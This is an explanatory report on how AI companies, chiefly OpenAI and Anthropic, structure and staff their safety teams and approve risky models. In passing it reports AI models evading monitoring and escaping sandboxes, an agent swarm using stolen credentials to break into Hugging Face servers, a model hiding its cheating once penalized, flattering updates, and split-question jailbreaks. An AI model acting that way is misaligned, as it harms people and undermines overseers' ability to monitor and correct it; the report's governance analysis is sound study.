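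Ethics chiefs tend to have less authority, since their subject has no threshold or test that a model must pass. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist and former head of its mission alignment team, left around the same time. A chief scientist concerned with safety may have influence despite having few staff. Legg's standing at DeepMind comes from having founded it, and his council had a role in the 2025 framework. Microsoft's responsible-AI officer had an office, a standard and access to top executives. Crampton took that post in 2019 and still held it in 2025.

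Safety leaders whose authority comes from a rulebook or from founding the company seem to last longer than those hired to lead a safety team, but the sample is small and OpenAI dominates it. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, also left after less than a year in the job, in the same wave of departures as its longtime chief operating officer. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders ahead of a stock market listing. Short tenures there partly reflect OpenAI's management, and the departures alone do not show that the company was pushing safety staff out. A new head of safety still needs time to learn which warnings colleagues tend to play down, and few have had much time to do so.

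A formal vote is the rarest of these powers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has one, because some decisions need the officer's approval. This is the strongest safety post at any of these companies, and the first two people to hold it, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders who also built models in senior research jobs.

Combining the two jobs has practical advantages. Someone who runs research can change a training method or shift computing power to safety without having to persuade anyone, and knows the models well enough to spot a weak test. A separate safety chief may win the argument and still wait weeks for chips. But when two executives disagree, someone has to give reasons, and the meetings and memos leave a record. One person holding both jobs can make the same trade-off without recording the case for caution. The combination is easier to defend where somebody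 else receives the test results directly, as Amazon's security chief and lawyers were to do, and hardest to defend where the chief executive hears bad news only through the person who holds both jobs.

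## Central safety teams and safety staff spread across the company

Some AI companies put their safety staff in a central team, with its own head, that serves or reviews the rest of the company. Others embed them in the research or product groups whose models they assess. The choice affects who sees a problem first, how quickly someone fixes it and who decides whether the fix is good enough.

### One finding under each design

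Suppose a biologist on the safety staff discovers that a new model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen but gives useful help when a user breaks the request into ordinary-looking laboratory questions.

A biologist on a central team will probably find this attack late, because developers tend to submit a model for review when it is nearly finished. A colleague repeats the attack, and outside experts judge whether the answers give more help than a search engine would. The biologist writes a report, and the head of the team takes it to the people who advise on the launch, who at OpenAI are the Safety Advisory Group. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI has promised to document relevant reports to the group along with its decision and reasoning, and to give employees a summary on request. A launch manager therefore can't easily lose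 the record of the finding.

The central team usually can't retrain the model, so it passes the problem to engineers who have never seen the attack and already have a list of bugs to fix before launch. The engineers can train the model to recognize split requests or, more quickly, add a classifier that blocks the answers. The biologist then retries the attack with variations. If the fix holds, the central team adds the attack to the tests it runs on every later model and checks whether older products have the same weakness.

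A biologist embedded in the group that trains the model tests early versions every few days and may find the weakness weeks sooner than a central team would. The engineer who chose the training data sits nearby, so the two can add examples of split requests to the next round of training and check the results the following morning, without writing a report or calling a meeting. But the biologist's manager, who also has to deliver the model on time, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The only record may be a chat thread, and a team elsewhere in the company that built a product on an earlier version may never hear of the problem.

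### The case for embedding

Safety problems are easier to fix early in a model's development. Before training starts, a company can remove hazardous material from the data, and halfway through it can still change what the training rewards. A week before launch, it can mostly only add a filter or postpone the launch. Embedded specialists tend to meet less resistance because they ask for changes early.

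Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended embedding in August 2026, saying that the company had made safety part of model development. In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had given staff a similar reason for placing safety teams under a research vice president. He wanted the teams to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, as The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports.

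Embedding may also make engineers less likely to ignore reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that a central team has benefits but can become a place where a company files warnings and does nothing about them. Engineers may also see a central team's demands as paperwork. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers working with a technology company set out to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI, but found that the more pressing problem was project staff who resisted or ignored the process. The study covered one organization and included only five formal interviews, though the researchers also sat in on meetings.

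### The case for a central team

Some risks become visible only when someone combines several findings. A biologist in one group may conclude that a model gives modest help with laboratory work, while a tester in another group finds that it can carry out long tasks without supervision. Neither result looks alarming alone, but together they suggest that the model could guide a novice through a project lasting weeks. When safety staff are embedded in separate groups, nobody may be responsible for comparing the two results.

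A central team can also hold every product to the same standard. Specialists spread across several groups may apply different standards of acceptable risk, and the group with the tightest deadline has the most reason to choose the loosest. Central staff aren't responsible for meeting launch dates. Banks keep their risk departments separate from their traders for a similar reason. Critics of OpenAI's July reorganization likewise argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

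Much of the disagreement is about why dangerous findings go unfixed. Embedding safety specialists in engineering teams should help a great deal if engineers hear of the findings too late or can't reproduce them. It will change little if engineers hear in time but their manager decides the fix isn't worth making, because the embedded specialist reports to the same manager.

### What safety and ethics staff have told researchers

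Most of the direct evidence comes from interviews with responsible-AI and ethics staff, who worked mainly on problems such as fairness in products already on sale. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning without an ethics role. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies in the first half of 2023. None of these studies measured whether one way of organizing staff led to safer products than another. They describe staff members' experiences, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, and many declined, some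 because of non-disclosure agreements.

The interviews support the argument for involving ethics staff early. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they could shape a product when its team consulted them at the design stage, but that late reviews led to a rush before the deadline. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams inside product or engineering divisions also knew more about upcoming products and could set their priorities by risk.

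But knowing about a problem early did not give them the power to fix it. One applied scientist, whom a company had brought in to reduce the harms of a major product, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Staff generally had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may delay the product team's launch. Several thought this division of labor was right and saw their role as informing the product managers who make the decisions.

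Embedded staff also had to justify their work by the host group's measures. Those in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express its value in clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, none of which measures the harm they prevented.

Central teams could go unnoticed. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about such teams. Only six replied, a tiny sample, and just one of them had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company. In another interview, a director said that small teams could not audit every product and that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias.

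Many companies had not really chosen either design. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on the subject alone and 11 volunteered their time outside their official jobs. Volunteers are as close to the product as embedded specialists, but they lack the hours and the mandate. In *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), two practitioners described giving up such duties because they clashed with their main work. Reorganizations also hurt this work, because staff without formal power depend on people they know. An intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues had three managers in three months.

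The work has become more professional since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. From 2023 onward, researchers reported more dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and standard documentation. But more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Only two included controlled experiments, so the field has learned a lot about complaints but little about which arrangement works. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are mostly unfavorable to the industry.

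Safety teams at frontier developers now have published danger thresholds, but most of these interviewees did not. The interviews are therefore probably a better guide to what happens when a finding falls below a threshold, or concerns a harm without one, than to what happens when a finding crosses one.

### The closures at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta each disbanded a responsible-AI team in 2023 but ended up with opposite designs. In March, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped product groups turn the company's AI principles into design decisions. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. At the time of the reorganization, a vice president told staff that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest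 models to customers quickly.

Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it was increasing its investment in the field. The office still set the rules, but fewer people were left to help engineers apply them. One former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know what to do with them.

That November, Meta instead broke up its central Responsible AI team. Most members joined the generative AI product group, and some went to the group that builds the company's AI infrastructure. Meta said they would all continue to support responsible AI work across the company. They moved closer to the products, but they no longer shared a manager whose main job was responsible AI.

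Both companies were hurrying to release generative AI products, and neither published evidence that its new arrangement worked better. The cases show that an ethics team can lose its place under either design when executives want to move faster, but they don't show which design is safer.

### Research for future models and safety for current ones

Companies have also separated long-term alignment research from the work of keeping released products safe. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had one team for current models, another for dangerous abilities in the next models, and its Superalignment team for the more distant future.

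There are good reasons to keep long-term safety research and abuse work in separate teams. A research project may take a year and fail, while an abuse team may face a new emergency every day. If the same people do both, they will usually put off the research to deal with the emergencies. The jobs also need different skills and attract different people. Someone who joined a company to work out how to control a superhuman system may not want to work on spam.

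Separating alignment researchers from deployment staff has drawbacks for both. Alignment researchers see fewer real failures and have less influence over products. They are also easier to cut, because no launch depends on them. Deployment staff lack the time and methods to look for causes. If a user split a harmful biology request into several questions, deployment staff might just block the answers with a classifier. An alignment researcher would want to know why the model judged each question by its wording and missed the purpose of the whole conversation, since the same flaw could show up in conversations about hacking or fraud.

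The jobs began to overlap when current models misbehaved in ways that researchers had expected of future ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and later traced the fault partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model had learned to please the people rating it, as the simulated robot in the 2017 experiment had, so this was both a product fault and an alignment failure.

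By 2026 the failures were more dangerous. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that models in internal use at AI companies had evaded monitoring, escaped sandboxes (isolated test environments) and reached the open internet. An abuse team that detects a hacking attempt now has to ask whether a user ordered it or the model started it, and alignment researchers need the same logs to find out. In September, OpenAI listed protection against cyber abuse alongside alignment and monitoring among its safeguards for Astra. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a single sequence in which the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely in internal use, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release.

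Long-term research still needs some protection from this merger. A team that only removes the failures it can see may teach a model to hide them. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. That problem takes slower work than an incident team can usually do.

### Mixed designs

A company can combine the two designs by having safety staff sit with the engineers but be hired, paid and reviewed by a central head. The biologist would still find the weakness early and fix it with the engineer nearby, but would also record it in a central register. The launch group could repair the fault, but only the central team could declare it closed. However, engineers may share less with a colleague who reports elsewhere, and the central team needs enough people to check repairs without causing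 delays.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in August 2026, when it denied having disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. One person could therefore compare their findings. But safety was still under a research vice president, so the leaders had less distance from model development than a fully separate team would have.

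In another mixed arrangement, a central team builds the tools and leaves their use to local teams. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) reports on semi-independent business units whose central teams often supplied templates and training without requiring anyone to use them. Developers were more likely to use resources built into the software they already worked with. This arrangement suits routine tests, which a central team can write once for every product. It helps less with new attacks such as the split questions, which someone has to think of first, and local teams still decide whether to act. One engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that getting people to act on a fairness metric was a separate task from adding it to the company's testing platform.

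Some companies have begun to embed safety assessors employed by outside organizations. In November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure on-site environment, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has also run a pilot, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals follow. Embedded assessors can see the engineering work up close without depending on the launch manager for promotion. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the early pilots did not cover every safety-critical part of the companies' internal use of AI.

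## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has moved between central and embedded safety teams since 2023, and few of these teams have kept the same head for two years. At the start of 2024 it had three safety teams. Safety Systems was responsible for models already on sale, Preparedness tested upcoming models for dangerous abilities, and Superalignment worked on the safety of AI smarter than people. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, two other teams, dealt with policy and the company's stated purpose. By December 2026 OpenAI had closed three of the five teams, and it disputes a report that it had also closed Preparedness.

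### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The feedback method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which they could not do reliably for a system much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then have it do most of the work.

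In December 2023 the team published an experiment that used existing models to imitate the problem. The researchers trained GPT-4 on examples labeled by a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to see whether GPT-4 would copy the small model's mistakes. With their best method, GPT-4 performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the small model but below what GPT-4 can do when trained on correct answers.

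Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder and a board member. No later safety team at the company had a head that senior. OpenAI also pledged the team 20% of its computing power. In November 2023, Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever soon apologized and, according to Gizmodo, signed a letter supporting Altman with more than 700 employees. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, on whom the team still partly depended, lost his board seat.

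In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks of confidential information. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had spent some time on safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relays a report by The Information, describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

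On May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost a decade. Leike immediately followed with a post saying "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Within days OpenAI dissolved the team, which by then had about 25 people, and said it was redistributing the work across the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

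Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded publicly that they didn't yet know when the company's more capable models would meet its safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines," according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). This promise concerned launches, but Leike's main complaint was that the company had invested too little in research for models that did not exist yet, and delaying a release does little for that research.

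Sutskever started his own company, and Leike went to Anthropic. John Schulman, another co-founder, became the lead for alignment but left for Anthropic in August 2024. That month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left in the previous several months. This was a critic's estimate, and it covered safety staff well beyond the 25 on Superalignment. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what they could publish.

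### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing came up again with the AGI Readiness team. Miles Brundage led the team as senior adviser and counseled OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. His team studied policy and economics and had no part in training or testing models. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. The company then closed the team and moved its staff to other departments, and the economics researchers began reporting to its new chief economist.

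Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), he said OpenAI had put increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research, and that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. He hoped to be more effective at a nonprofit. He does not seem to have left in a quarrel, since he thanked Altman, among others, for comments on drafts of his announcement. His team, like Superalignment, ended when its leader left. Either OpenAI had built these teams around particular people, or it did not want the work enough to look for a new leader.

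Altman had by then announced another team, Mission Alignment, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He announced it on September 25, 2024, the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. The researcher Joshua Achiam was to lead the team and report to Altman, which gave him a more direct line to the chief executive than most safety leaders have had.

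The Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams in recent weeks and made Achiam its "chief futurist." Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, though some press accounts describe it as the successor. Superalignment ran experiments on how to control superhuman systems, while Mission Alignment focused on the company itself and had less than a third as many people.

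Achiam resigned in July 2026, four days before news that OpenAI's head of safety systems was also leaving, according to a Gizmodo timeline.

### Preparedness, from Madry to Scandinaro

Preparedness has changed heads more often than any other safety team at OpenAI. The company set it up in late 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to track and reduce catastrophic risks in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its findings mattered more to launches than Superalignment's did, because OpenAI's written release procedure depended on them.

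In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. The Information revealed the move in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Days later, US senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns." A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all." Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over his team, and Tejal Patwardhan ran it day to day.

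Candela left the post in about March 2025. He announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team because he wanted to return to hands-on work after years in management. OpenAI did not name a successor. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with a focus on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The company had also put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair serves for one year. Sandhini Agarwal had been chair for two months and decided what protections were needed after each test result.

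By April 2025, more than a year before the Financial Times reported the preparedness team's end, OpenAI had already spread preparedness work over several teams. This separated the people who ran the tests from those who judged the results, which is a real safeguard. But the version of the Preparedness Framework published that month did not name the advisory group's members, so outsiders could not tell who was judging the results. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety work had been so divided up that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

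The same revision removed persuasion from the list of risks that OpenAI tracked under the framework, but kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Removing persuasion narrowed the team's mandate more than any change of leader had.

The top post stayed empty for most of a year. Altman advertised it in December 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it.

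### Safety moves under research

On March 24, 2026, Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information, which first reported the change, said he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale." In the same message, he said OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model. The teams may have lost little by the change, since Altman was saying that other work needed his attention.

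By July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, was deciding where the safety teams fit in the company. He told staff that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, previously a vice president of research and the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. His responsibilities included aligning models and testing them for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

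In a memo seen by Wired, Chen gave his reason as "we are training models at a much faster cadence." The time between releases had also shrunk. A faster schedule strengthens the case for embedding, but it also puts more pressure on the one person who, under Chen's plan, was responsible for both the schedule and the safety of the released models.

Glaese came to the job from alignment, so she already had safety experience. Her successor would inherit the same two duties but may have a different background. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company had now placed its safety organization under a research lead twice in less than two years. Agarwal also left that month, so OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, a former chair of its advisory group and the former head of Mission Alignment within weeks. In August, according to Axios, Wired found that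 the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The reorganization overlapped with the worst safety failure OpenAI had disclosed. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

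In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, called the change streamlining. Brockman described it as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. One person told the Financial Times of a "bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough. Leike, by then at Anthropic, repeated his complaint about shiny products.

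On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson pointed to the leaders for cyber, biology and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Next Web added this denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that the division of the work by subject was not in dispute.

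The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether three leaders with the same boss still make up a team. OpenAI has a reasonable case, because the work continues, the people are still there, and Jain still sees all the findings. But she also runs the rest of safety, and neither account names anyone below her whose whole job is to put the risks together, as Scandinaro's was until July. The Financial Times was therefore right that a unit with its own head had gone, though its function remained, as OpenAI said.

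The test results that summer partly support OpenAI. On August 7, about a week after the reported closure, the company gave its first warning about the hacking ability of the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Someone was still running the tests, and the leadership acted on the results. But The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. If the team produced most of the evidence in its last months, as it may have, the Astra case is weak evidence of how the new arrangement will handle the next model.

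### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (also quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no details of any violation.

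Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can catch a model's misconduct by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had helped investigate why this monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's class. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing," which employees of several AI companies took up that summer in a petition for international tools to slow AI development. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees.

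The three replied on October 8 with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about security concerns over a technique behind Astra. They argue that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. They also deny knowingly going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

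Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been trying to get companies to commit jointly to preserving monitorability, which meant constantly talking to outsiders. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

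Wang said she heard the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, so the executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI stood by its decision the next day, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It still did not say what each person had done. In its comments to Fortune, it did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident, so the public evidence for a link with METR is Korbak's own account.

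The letter suggests an explanation in which neither side acted in bad faith. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time." Under those conditions, an employee could share something he believed the rules allowed, and the security department could see it as a serious breach. This would fit Korbak's and perhaps Balesni's cases better than Wang's, which concerned email. It would not explain why OpenAI fired three people at once for such different conduct, or why it didn't warn them instead. In his 2024 case, Aschenbrenner too said he had removed the sensitive parts of the material before showing it to outsiders.

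California's protections for safety staff would have offered limited help here, because they do not cover reports to a private organization such as METR. None of the three says in the letter that they were reporting a legal violation. Their employer had brought METR in for the work they were doing, and that kind of contact depends almost entirely on company rules.

In their letter they asked OpenAI to set clearer rules of this kind, preserve the monitorability of its models, and keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR or restrict what it could see. OpenAI did not drop METR, which took part in the November pilots of embedded assessors along with Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. In its announcement, OpenAI also set out how assessors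 may hold discussions with employees, which partly meets the letter's request for written rules.

It is harder to tell whether the dismissals made the remaining staff more cautious, because people who stay silent leave no public record. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. But David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, publicly resigned that same week and called for safeguards like those in the nuclear industry, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported.

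### Changes of substance and changes of name

The reporting line changed most. In 2023 a co-founder with a seat on the board led one of the safety teams, and until March 2026 the chief executive oversaw safety directly. Since July 2026, a specialist who finds that a model has a dangerous hacking ability reports it to Jain. Jain reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Glaese presumably reports to Chen, the chief research officer, who made this arrangement. A warning can still reach Altman, but it passes through several people with a schedule to keep, and they may soften it.

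The safety teams' mandate shrank mainly in 2024. OpenAI still does alignment research, some of it by people like Korbak on problems similar to Superalignment's. But no later team has had controlling superhuman AI as its only job, with a deadline and a promised share of the company's chips. The closest work since July 2026 is on AI self-improvement, one of three subjects under Jain. The preparedness mandate is nearly intact apart from persuasion, and the three leaders' subjects match the three risks that remained in the framework in 2025.

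Head count is the least certain measure. Superalignment had about 25 people and Mission Alignment had seven, but most of their members moved to other jobs or left for other companies, so these figures don't show a trend. OpenAI has grown a great deal since 2023, so its safety staff could have increased in number while shrinking as a share of its workforce.

Some of the other changes were mostly changes of title. Jain took over a post that Weng and Heidecke had held, with much the same duties. The new title of "chief futurist", by contrast, went to a man who had just lost his team. The change to Preparedness was partly one of title. Its work had already been spread over several teams in 2025, which hardly anyone outside the company noticed, and Scandinaro's hiring briefly gave it a head again. The role he gave up in July 2026 had been vacant for most of the year before he arrived.

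## Safety roles and teams inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which Jan Leike and other safety staff joined after leaving OpenAI, organizes its safety work under one document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and makes one executive responsible for carrying it out. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. It became a public company in November, which changed who could overrule whom.

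### The teams and their part in training

The rewritten policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for security, alignment, Safeguards and policy work. Anthropic publishes the goals with some redactions and grades its own progress toward them, but does not treat them as binding. Researchers lead the best-known teams. Leike helped lead alignment research after he arrived in 2024, Chris Olah built up the interpretability team, and Logan Graham ran the Frontier Red Team. The policy does not name these researchers or give their teams a vote.

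Alignment staff have to judge the training process as well as the finished model. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this conclusion on four weaker judgments, which concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, the processes that produced the current models, and the results of an alignment assessment. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the processes it actually used would produce such a misalignment. Weak judgments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but these probably overlap, because most of them depend on how models behave in tests, and Anthropic concedes that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

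The same report describes the checks during training. Automated monitors go through records of what a model did, sandboxes isolate the model, and staff review code changes. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, which is an odd choice because the document assesses whether Claude can be trusted.

Anthropic set one of its Safeguards goals, ran the comparison to test it and judged the result itself. The goal, set in February 2026, was to build a method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for getting past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Staff built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties the company had run since April on its biological weapons classifiers.

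Policy staff have had a larger role in safety since the rewrite, because Anthropic now relies on persuading governments and rivals to adopt measures it won't promise to take alone. How much their work improves safety depends on what they ask for. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI law was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

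### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) at least six duties:

1. Propose changes to the policy when it needs them.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, using the risk assessments.
3. Check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources.
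5. Receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy.
6. Decide how to interpret and apply the policy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, succeeded Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the officer, and neither does Anthropic's online log of policy changes through May 2026, so readers cannot tell from these documents whether Kaplan still holds the post. The policy does not bar the officer from also running research.

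If the officer does run research, the fourth duty becomes easier because a research chief already controls people and chips, but the sixth becomes awkward. One of the policy's most important thresholds depends on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic admits that this threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". An officer who leads that research would be judging how much AI has sped up their own department, and that judgment would determine how much extra caution the department has to accept.

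The policy offers partial protection against this conflict. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names, and they can send the report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to tell the public. An update posted in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might break the rules.

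These channels work best for clear breaches, such as a skipped test or a missed deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several small lapses of this kind, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A researcher who thinks the officer has interpreted a threshold too generously has a harder case to make, since interpreting thresholds is the officer's job. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year won't settle such a dispute, because it checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

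### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's main safety decisions run through its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, the process goes as follows:

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticize it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead.
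4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Because the criticism is sent with the report, directors and trustees can see where staff disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic must also show the complete report to at least 200 employees. Until July, it promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a lightly redacted version. The company said that as it grew, some material had become too sensitive to share so widely.

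The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. A chief executive who disagreed with the officer could try to appoint someone else.

The board and the trust have to approve a report only when marginal risk, the comparison with the danger from rivals' models, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy does not specify who decides whether it has. In practice the drafters and the two executives would decide first, even though the exception limits their own authority.

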